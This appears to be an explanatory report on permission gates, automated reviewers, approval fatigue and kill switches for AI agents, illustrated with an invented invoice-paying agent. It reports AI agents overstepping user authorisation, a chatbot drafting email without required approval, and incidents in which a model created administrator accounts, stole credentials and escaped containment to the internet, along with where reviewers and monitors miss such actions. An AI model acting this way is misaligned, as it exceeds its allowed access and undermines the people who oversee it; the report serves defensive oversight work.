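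Two further checks supplement the reviewer. One scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take over the agent. The other applies when the agent hands work to a subagent, a second agent it starts for part of the job. Inside the subagent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so almost anything would look authorised. The reviewer therefore examines the task before the handover and can refuse it. It also checks the subagent's actions before the results come back, but then it only adds a warning.

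When the gate refuses an action, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get round the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the process instead.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems, most of them research proposals, that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 21 systems, eleven define their rules formally, in mathematical terms, and twelve enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgement. Nobody had proved for any of the 21 that the enforcement code always follows the rules. Two of the projects formally analysed their designs but not the programs that implement them.

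The systems may still work, and proofs of this kind are hard. But the code that enforces permissions is a small part of an agent, so Michael and Roesner think it is a good place to start.

The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely control. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval", apparently because a model had classified the user's request as implying permission. The researchers could observe only how the products behaved in May and June 2026, so some of this may have changed.

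### What a gate can't enforce

Even a perfectly built gate cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He showed that they can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property.

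A monitor can enforce the rule "never send a message after reading a file" by recording only whether the program has read a file. If the program has, the monitor halts it before it sends anything. A gate that refuses one action and lets the agent continue can't enforce any more rules than a monitor that halts the agent, because both have the same information.

The result excludes some rules that a company might care about:

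- **Every genuine invoice gets paid eventually.** However late a payment is, it could still arrive tomorrow, so the rule never visibly breaks.
- **Nobody outside can work out our prices from what the agent does.** A single run can't settle this, because it depends on whether the agent would have acted differently if the prices had been different. A gate can enforce a stricter substitute, such as "no outside email after opening the price list", but that blocks harmless emails too.
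- **Every invoice gets paid within 30 days.** This one does break at a definite moment, but the gate still can't enforce it, because it can't stop the clock.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as time passing. A monitor can enforce "no login for three minutes after a failed attempt", because it can block the login. It can't enforce "deliver within three minutes of a request", because it can't make the delivery happen. So a gate can stop the invoice agent from paying too much, but the company needs something else, perhaps a daily list of overdue bills, to make sure bills are paid at all.

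Schneider's result also depends on two of Anderson's requirements, that the monitor is tamper-proof and always invoked. Schneider warned that the second is hard to meet in practice, because a system may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside the system, and the rule has to cover them all.

Several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, so the company can write short, separate rules for payees, amounts and accounts, and test each one alone.

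### Catching harm that builds up

A monitor can also keep a history of actions, including a running total of payments. Without that total, the invoice agent could send $600,000 in an hour and stay within both of its limits.

Suppose the company adds a rolling cap of $50,000 an hour. The gate adds up everything the agent has sent in the past 60 minutes and refuses any payment that would push the total over the cap. If the agent has already sent $47,000, the gate allows a $3,000 payment but refuses a $4,000 one. Schneider's monitor can enforce this rule because any violation would occur at one identifiable payment. The most the company can lose in an hour is now $50,000, a twelfth of the earlier figure.

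If the counter for a $50,000 hourly cap reset on the hour, an agent could send $50,000 at 9:59 and another $50,000 at 10:00. The gate also has to check and record each payment in one step. If it checks two $5,000 requests before recording either, both can pass when the total is $45,000, taking it to $55,000. The gate should keep a single total for the bank account, because three agents with separate caps could send $150,000 between them.

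Many errors still fit under the cap. If the agent got stuck in a loop and paid the same $400 invoice 120 times, it would send $48,000 without reaching it. Comparing invoice numbers would stop the loop at the second payment. Split payments also get through, unless the gate keeps a separate total for each invoice. A slow error that stays just under $50,000 an hour could send nearly $1.2 million in a day, so the company probably wants a daily cap as well. Running totals don't help with a single wrong payment.

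The cap will also block some legitimate payments. If 100 genuine invoices averaging $900 fall due in the same hour, almost half of the $90,000 total has to wait. The delay is usually harmless for bills, but if it happens every month, someone will be tempted to raise the cap. The company could send the excess to a person for approval, or set the cap from its own records of busy hours.

Some combinations of permitted actions cause harm that adding up the money involved would not reveal. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email, but if it does one right after the other, it could leak customer data. Errico's specification calls for a gate that keeps the history of the whole session, including the user's original request and the data the agent has read, and checks each new action against it. The gate would always block some actions, such as deleting a live database.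 It would allow others depending on the context, such as deleting records when the user has asked the agent to clean up test data. If the context isn't enough to decide, the gate would hold the action until it has more information or a person steps in.

A history like this could catch leaks that a payment cap can't, but a person or a model usually has to judge whether an action fits what the user wanted. A fixed rule against sending email after reading customer records is much easier to test, and it would rarely block legitimate work by an agent that only pays invoices.

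## Do human approvers and automated reviewers catch dangerous actions?

In the largest experiment so far, people who approved an agent's actions one at a time let most of the dangerous ones through. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code stopped far more of the same commands. But in tests it has missed anywhere from about 6% to 81% of dangerous actions, depending on which ones the testers gave it.

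### People and the reviewer on the same commands

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a custom-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

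The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

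The set-up is a bigger worry than the sample size, since chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. Anthropic was again testing its own product. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Each tester faced only one obvious planted command, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler dangers. It also counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

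Anthropic also doesn't say whether the planted prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could be due to differences between the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late. But these flaws would have to be very large to explain a sixfold gap, so the automated reviewer probably does catch obvious dangers better than a typical person, though the true gap may be smaller.

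### What people do with real prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic reads this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but the figure alone is weak evidence of that because nearly all the requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read the plans but doesn't show that they spot danger, since people also reject plans that aren't what they wanted.

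By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". Without an automatic reviewer, much of what these agents do would realistically get no review.

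Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This also favours the automated reviewer, but the flagging alone could produce the difference. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 60 in each end in serious harm. If the software flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally dangerous.

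Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so manual sessions may include more work where a mistake is serious. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. The result fits the experiment but wouldn't be convincing on its own.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

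In March 2026, Anthropic measured how often the automated reviewer blocked harmless actions and how often it missed dangerous ones. The false-positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The reviewer missed nine of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, a false-negative rate of 17%. Its quick first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of them, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. The slower second stage removes most of those false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through.

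Nine misses out of 52 leave a lot of room for chance. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which for a miss rate p in n cases runs from the lower to the upper value of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, this gives 0.196 ± 0.102, or about 9% to 30%. The reviewer might miss one overeager action in eleven or nearly one in three.

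The interval also assumes a random sample, but Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be the hardest for a model to detect too.

Anthropic found that in most of the cases the reviewer missed, it had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The request could be mistaken for permission to overwrite the history, but it doesn't cover that. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

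### Why an outside test found 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested unclear consent with 128 requests for four chores: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The user's aim was clear in each request, but it was often unclear how much the user had authorised. One request was "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". A fixed rule determined which jobs that covered, and there were similarly named jobs alongside them that the agent had to leave alone.

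The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and Claude Code's automatic mode let 115 of them (81%) through. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (about 20%). A language model classified the actions as authorised or not, and a person who checked 50 of its classifications agreed with 44.

Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from edits inside the project folder, which skip the reviewer. These edits made up 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions. The reviewer missed 64 of the other 91, or 70%, so the edits explain about 11 points of the 64-point gap.

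The rest comes from the choice of cases and the ambiguity of consent, which are hard to separate. Anthropic's cases arose in ordinary work, and each was wrong enough for someone to object. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The reviewer doesn't receive the results of the agent's tool calls, so it often couldn't check whose job the agent was cancelling.

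Ji and colleagues say that the two rates aren't comparable, and 81% is not an estimate of what a typical user faces. It is still a fair warning to anyone who gives vague instructions. If the invented company tells its invoice agent to "settle the outstanding Miller bill" and has two suppliers called Miller, a reviewer that can't see the supplier records is in the same position as the one tested. The test covered only one agent model, in April 2026. It also had no human participants, so it doesn't show that people would have done better.

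Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

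More context doesn't help if the danger is somewhere the reviewer never looks. A command such as "make clean" runs whatever instructions a project file contains, so the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks with harm hidden in a tool the user had asked the agent to run, and paired each with a "safe twin" that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

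A reviewing model that read the whole conversation cut the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm from 72% to 18%. But it also blocked the command in 62% of the safe versions of those tasks, so it was mostly blocking commands indiscriminately. Wu and colleagues then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the reviewer a record of what changed before it decided. Harm fell to 8% of dangerous tasks, and the reviewer blocked only 1% of the safe versions.

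A trial run works only if the system can undo it, so it suits changes to files better than payments. The invoice company can't send $4,000 as a test, but it could show the automated reviewer or a person what the payment would do to the supplier's account.

These are the main published miss rates:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 obvious commands | 86% | Anthropic |
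| Claude Code's reviewer | The same 1,053 commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code's reviewer | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code's reviewer | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code's reviewer, strengthened | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 7% | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Claude Code's automatic mode | 142 actions after ambiguous requests | 81% | Ji and colleagues |

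The low rates come mostly from synthetic or obvious cases. Each company wrote or chose its own test, so OpenAI's 9.7% doesn't show that its reviewer is better than Anthropic's at 17%.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Even a good reviewer spends most of its blocks on harmless actions, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The 10 is invented, but Anthropic's March rates then give:

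- **Harmless actions blocked:** 0.4% of 9,990, or about 40.
- **Dangerous actions let through:** 17% of 10, or one or two. The interval of 9% to 30% makes it one to three.
- **Dangerous actions blocked:** about eight.

About five in six of the roughly 48 blocks are false alarms. If only one of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, nearly all the blocks would be false alarms. A person who checked each block would soon learn to expect a false alarm.

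By the same calculation, the reviewer's first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one dangerous one on average. Adding the second stage avoids about 810 interruptions but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one action can do. It looks reasonable for editing code, but much less so for deleting customer databases.

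At 120 an hour, 10,000 payments would take about 83 hours. If the invoice agent's reviewer had these error rates, which nobody has tested on payments, it would hold up 40 good payments and let through one or two bad ones. The cap limits the loss from each bad payment to $5,000, whatever the reviewer's error rate.

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask. Without the reviewer, a person would have faced 720 prompts. These proportions depend on the kind of work and the sandbox's settings. They show roughly how much interruption the reviewer can save, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

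### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to approval requests after seeing many of them. The problem is older than AI agents. In cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, people who have watched an automatic system work correctly many times check it less, and people who hear mostly false alarms respond slowly or not at all. Permission prompts encourage both habits because the agent is usually right, which makes most prompts unnecessary.

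Approval prompts can also leave out what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and the files they work on, and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" agrees to whatever that script does, and reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help much.

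*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person for approval more often can make an agent less safe, because the person gets tired. The argument is based on modelling and wasn't tested on people. Rough numbers from Anthropic's experiment can illustrate it, using the same ten dangerous actions and two invented gates. The first gate sends a person 1,000 actions, including all ten dangerous ones. If the person is tired enough to stop only 5% of the dangerous actions, they stop 0.5 on average. The second gate sends 40 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, to someone who is still fresh and stops 17% of those eight, or about 1.4 on average. The second gate stops more dangerous actions, even though two of the ten never reach a person.

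Both results are poor, and the 17% and 5% figures come from a single study. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes the same decline only as a hypothesis for later research.

### Should people review only plans and irreversible steps?

A common proposal is for people to review only the agent's plan and its irreversible steps, instead of approving routine commands. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives this some support, and fewer prompts should cause less fatigue. But the best available test of fewer, more consequential prompts had discouraging results.

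Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for one day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model passed to them, including all seven oversteps. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

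The group that had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the oversteps, and the group with a model's help blocked 53.9%. The group that set its own rules blocked about 40%, although its members saw an average of only 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked about an overstep, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't confirm that.

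The result is limited because a session took about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue, and more than a third of the actions were oversteps, far more than in normal use. Some oversteps were mild. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport unasked, and they may not have minded. This is one reason not to compare the 59.6% with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The difference between the rules group and the group with a model's help was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that people will read closely just because they have fewer prompts.

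A second difficulty with the reply is that it can be hard to tell which steps are irreversible. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a user asked the agent to update a database with a routine command that also deleted three tables, though nothing in the command's text showed that it would. A gate that requires human approval only for irreversible steps would have let the command through unless it could detect the command's effects.

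Approving a plan also leaves details open. Plan review can catch a wrong goal, but not a mistake the agent makes while carrying out the plan. Someone could approve a good plan for the invoice agent, such as "Pay this week's approved invoices", and have no chance to notice that the agent later reads $400 as $4,000.

So the reply is half right. Removing routine prompts makes sense if sandboxes, fixed limits and undo provide the protection those prompts were meant to provide. For the few decisions left to people, the prompt should show the action's exact effect. How well a trained person would do under those conditions is still unclear, because Anthropic's testers faced long runs of prompts and Yan's participants were not specialists. Anthropic warned in March that its automated reviewer couldn't replace "careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", but its own experiment suggests that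 people who have to review actions all day rarely do so carefully.

### Reviewing the whole run

Reviewers that judge each action alone miss some harmful sequences of actions, and so do payment caps. Suppose the invoice agent pays the same supplier $400 every working day for two weeks, each time against a slightly different invoice number. Each payment passes on its own, but someone who saw all ten would question them.

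The monitor that OpenAI added for its long-running model checks the whole run for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. When it pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can examine what happened and let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards on replayed tasks but gives no detection or false-alarm rates for those tests. The replays were imperfect because the model didn't always repeat the behaviour that had caused concern. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt less. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging, but the period was short and the group of users was limited.

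A long run gives a reviewer more chances to catch a problem. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's action-by-action reviewer would have refused at least one step in 96.1% of the runs in a difficult test set. If a harmful plan needs three dangerous steps and the reviewer has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, all three get through only 0.5% of the time. But the misses probably aren't independent, because a reviewer that takes "clean up the PR" as permission for the first step is likely to take it as permission for the next two.

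False alarms also add up over a run. At a rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. That is tolerable when the agent can try another way, but if each false alarm paused the whole session, users would soon look for a way to turn the monitor off.

A monitor that reviews whole runs may also act too late. By the time a pattern is visible, the first steps have taken effect and the supplier has received several $400 payments. The monitor can supplement a gate on each payment but can't replace it.

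## What must a kill switch do to stop an agent safely?

A kill switch has to stop an agent's effects as well as the agent. Shutting down the model prevents new tool calls, but payment orders already sent, programs the agent has started and passwords it has copied can all remain active. Stopping the agent also shouldn't cause new damage.

### Nine stages of a stop

Suppose the invented company's agent starts misreading invoices and overpaying suppliers. Stopping it completely takes nine stages:

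1. **Detect.** A monitor or an employee notices the overpayments.
2. **Decide.** Someone with the authority to stop the agent gives the order, or a program does so under a fixed rule.
3. **Halt the process.** The server shuts down the harness, whether or not the model would agree to stop. A typed "stop", like the ones Summer Yue sent her email agent, doesn't count.
4. **Revoke the credentials.** The bank stops accepting the agent's key, in case another program has a copy.
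5. **Cut the network.** A firewall blocks traffic from the agent's machine, in case something there is still running.
6. **Cancel actions under way.** An employee withdraws any payment orders that the bank has queued but not carried out. If the money has already reached a supplier, the company has to ask for it back.
7. **Stop helper agents.** The company shuts down any subagents and scheduled jobs that the agent set up.
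8. **Prevent a restart.** Many servers automatically restart a program that stops unexpectedly, so somebody has to turn that off.
9. **Confirm.** Somebody checks the bank's records for new payments.

The order can vary. The company should probably revoke the key first, because that stops payments from every program that uses it, including programs nobody knows about. But some services cache a key's valid status and may accept it for a while after it is revoked. Cutting the network before halting the process leaves the agent's memory intact for investigators.

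The later stages can take much longer than the first few. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, stopping the test runs was only the first step. In the first hours of 20 July, staff shut down six groups of programs that the model had created, removed 22 administrator accounts it had made and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The same day, they blocked the test from running again and cut off outgoing network traffic from the research sandboxes.

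By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models had been shut down. They then found another version of the model, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Killing only the agents' processes would have left the 22 accounts in place, and staff would have missed the extra version if they hadn't kept searching. Drills can reveal some of these gaps before an emergency.

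### Where a stop can act, and what else it breaks

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by the level at which they act, from the chips and buildings that run a model to the software and networks through which it affects the world. Each level has an owner, meaning whoever is technically able to carry out the stop. The owner may be neither the model's developer nor the company using it. Stops at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator could block a single internet address or disconnect many.

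For the invoice agent, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Who controls it | What the broad stop also breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Cancel the agent's key | Freeze the company's account | The company and its bank | Wages and all other payments |
| Harness | Shut down this agent | Shut down every agent on the server | The company | Other agents' work |
| Model service | Block the company's access | Withdraw the model for everyone | The model's developer | Every customer's products |
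| Network | Block one machine | Disconnect the whole site | The company or its network provider | Email, and the remote access that staff need for repairs |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the data centre | The data-centre operator | Services for unrelated customers |

The company would normally cancel the key, because that does the least collateral damage. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that responders find out where an incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. The company can prepare some of this in advance, for example by keeping the bank's out-of-hours number where on-call staff can find it.

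If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may require different owners to coordinate several broad stops at once. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures for data centres, including kill switches in chips, limits on the connections between chips and checks on what the chips are being used for. It also proposes defining in advance which AI abilities, such as copying itself without help, would trigger a halt. These measures are meant for dangers far larger than a wrong payment, and the invented company couldn't use most of them.

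### Why "off" can be dangerous

Suppose the server kills the agent just after the bank pays an invoice, before the agent has recorded the payment. The company's books still show the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again after the restart. The company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference that the payment software accepts only once, and by comparing its books with the bank's records before restarting the agent.

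Stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases could leave some records in both and others in neither. A single database can usually apply a group of changes either completely or not at all. A job that spans several systems often has no such protection, so the company needs to plan how to finish or reverse it.

Engineers have dealt with the same problem in machines. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

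- **Category 0** immediately removes power from the parts that drive the machine, which then comes to rest by itself.
- **Category 1** uses power to bring the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risks. For example, a heavy spinning drum may stop sooner if its motor brakes it than if it coasts with the power off. Resetting the emergency stop must not restart the machine by itself.

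The standard doesn't cover software agents, but the categories carry over fairly well. A category 0 stop would immediately kill the harness and cancel the bank key. In a category 1 stop, the harness would reject new tool calls, record what happened to the current payment, withdraw any queued orders and then lose the key. A category 2 stop would pause the agent but leave its key working.

Category 1 probably suits the invoice agent best, provided that ordinary code does the cleanup and a timer cancels the key after, say, ten seconds. If the agent did the cleanup itself and was confidently wrong, it might use the time to pay more wrong invoices. A category 2 pause is convenient while staff check a possible false alarm, but it's a poor emergency stop because anything with a copy of the key can still make payments.

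Some jobs have to continue after the agent doing them is stopped. If an agent controls the cooling in a server room, switching the agent off could let the machines overheat. A thermostat that runs the fans at full speed could take over at once. It would waste electricity, but it's simple enough to test thoroughly. Passing control to a person makes more sense when there is time to work out what the agent has left half done. If the agent was paying a company's bills, for example, an employee could pay the few urgent ones by hand.

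The company also can't always choose when its agent stops. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* says that OpenAI's monitor can halt a conversation when it identifies a possible problem, and that it may flag legitimate activity. So a company that builds its agent on a model monitored this way has to be ready for the agent to stop mid-task.

### Permission that expires by itself

A stop order can fail to arrive because the network is down or the control server has crashed. A heartbeat design deals with this by giving the agent permission to act that expires after a short time unless a separate system renews it.

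For the invoice agent, the payment gate could store an expiry time and refuse any payment once its clock passes that time. Every 15 seconds, a control service on another machine resets the expiry time to 60 seconds from now, as long as the monitor is working and nobody has ordered a stop. If the control service crashes, payments stop automatically within a minute. The agent must not be able to extend the expiry time or change the gate's clock.

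If each renewal lasts L seconds and the slowest action needs d seconds to take effect, the agent's effects end at most L + d seconds after the last renewal. With a 60-second permission and a bank order that takes five seconds, the limit is 65 seconds. A shorter permission would stop the agent sooner but cause more accidental stops. With renewals every 15 seconds, a 60-second permission stays valid through one or two lost messages, whereas a 20-second permission would lapse after one.

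OpenAI announced a system of this general kind, called Control Room, on 9 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works. Each research job registers with Control Room and receives an ID. Before the software that runs the model answers a request, it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more for it. The system also fails closed, meaning that model output stops if Control Room goes down.

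A job can keep making progress for up to 35 seconds after OpenAI's system issues a stop instruction, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. This delay occurs because the software stores recent answers from Control Room to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room stops the model's output but leaves the job's code running. A deletion script that an agent had already started could keep running, and any credentials the agent had copied would still work. Control Room makes it much faster to halt a model, but OpenAI still needs other ways to revoke access and cancel actions already under way.

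### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A switch that works in 35 seconds helps little if people take hours to decide to use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure the company adopted after the July incident. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events.

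OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something concerning. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have a separate 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. In principle, an agent could therefore run for about an hour after the system flagged the problem without anyone missing a deadline.

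Under this rule, staff might have decided differently on 27 June. They had traced that day's alert to a cybersecurity test and found agents using an internal service in ways nobody had intended. Knowing the activity came from a test wouldn't have been enough to let it continue, because the alarm was still correct. But the rule might not have applied, since the alert came from a cybersecurity tool and the rule is tied to OpenAI's newer monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions.

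The rule didn't guarantee a quick stop either. Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) that on 20 September an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a restricted training environment and ran for two and a half hours. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. The incident happened before OpenAI announced Control Room.

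OpenAI wants to rely less on people for shutdown decisions. In its August report, it described its end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". As a step towards this, the company is building software that ends a test if the staff it pages don't respond quickly. It is also building a tool to stop every test of a given type across the company. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI told two members of Congress on 2 September that its engineers were working on automated shutdown.

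OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies considerably between jobs. In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all training by trial and error and all testing that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more powerful Astra model, the requirement covered every use with tools.

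### What each minute of delay costs

The invoice agent's limits make it possible to put a price on a slow stop. At 120 payments an hour, the agent sends one every 30 seconds. If every payment is wrong and as large as the cap allows, the amount exposed after t minutes is

2 × t × $5,000 = $10,000 × t

so a 30-minute delay exposes $300,000. This assumes that the software spaces the payments evenly. If it only counts them over an hour, the agent could send all 120 in the first few minutes and expose $600,000 before the half hour was up.

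With the rolling cap of $50,000 an hour, the gate starts refusing payments after the tenth, about five minutes in. A 30-minute delay then exposes $50,000, a sixth of the earlier figure, and uneven spacing no longer matters. The table applies the same arithmetic to other delays, assuming even spacing and counting whole payments:

| Time until payments stop | Exposed without the hourly cap | Exposed with the hourly cap |
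|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 minutes | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 30 minutes | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 hour | $600,000 | $50,000 |
| 2.5 hours | $1,500,000 | $150,000 |

With the cap, stopping the agent after 50 minutes costs no more than stopping it after five, so people have time to investigate. After an hour, the earliest payments drop out of the rolling total and the agent can start spending again.

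The delay starts with the first wrong payment, which may be long before the alarm. Suppose the agent goes wrong at 9:00, the monitor raises an alarm at 9:20, staff spend 30 minutes deciding whether to stop the agent, and the switch takes another minute. Payments stop at 9:51, with $510,000 exposed if there is no hourly cap. An instant switch would save only $10,000. Pausing the agent at 9:20 and investigating afterwards would save about $300,000.

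### Objections to kill switches

The company can stop the invoice agent's payments without finding every copy of the agent, because the bank has to accept the agent's key wherever the model runs. For this agent, that mostly answers the common objection that AI has no single off switch because a model can run in several data centres at once. Axios reports, however, that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

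The objection is much stronger when an agent has broken into systems its operator doesn't control. OpenAI could shut down its own jobs in July, but Hugging Face had to replace the credentials stolen from its systems. A kill switch at the company running an agent can't guarantee such repairs to another organization's systems.

Responders may also stop the wrong agent. If three of the invented company's agents share a bank key, staff who notice a bad payment may not know which agent sent it, and cancelling the key stops all three. Giving each agent its own key solves most of this problem. An attacker could still plant false evidence to get an agent that is working properly shut down, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for a broad stop than for a narrow one.

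False alarms are costly too, but how costly depends on what the agent does. Let C be the cost of a pause, L the further loss if the alarm is real and the agent continues, and p the probability that the alarm is real. Continuing costs pL on average and pausing costs C, so pausing is cheaper when

p > C / L

If a half-hour pause costs the invoice company $200 in staff time and late fees, and continuing could lose $50,000 if the alarm is real, the company should pause whenever the chance of a real alarm is above 0.4%. If the pause cost $20,000, the threshold would be 40%. A good safe state makes pausing cheaper, so people can pause on weaker evidence.

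This calculation supports OpenAI's default of pausing when in doubt, at least for test runs, which can usually be restarted. But it treats each alarm separately, so it doesn't account for people responding less to alarms after many false ones.

The objection about misuse is harder to answer, because whoever can stop an AI system has power over everyone who depends on it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut both models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the US government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal standard for using it.

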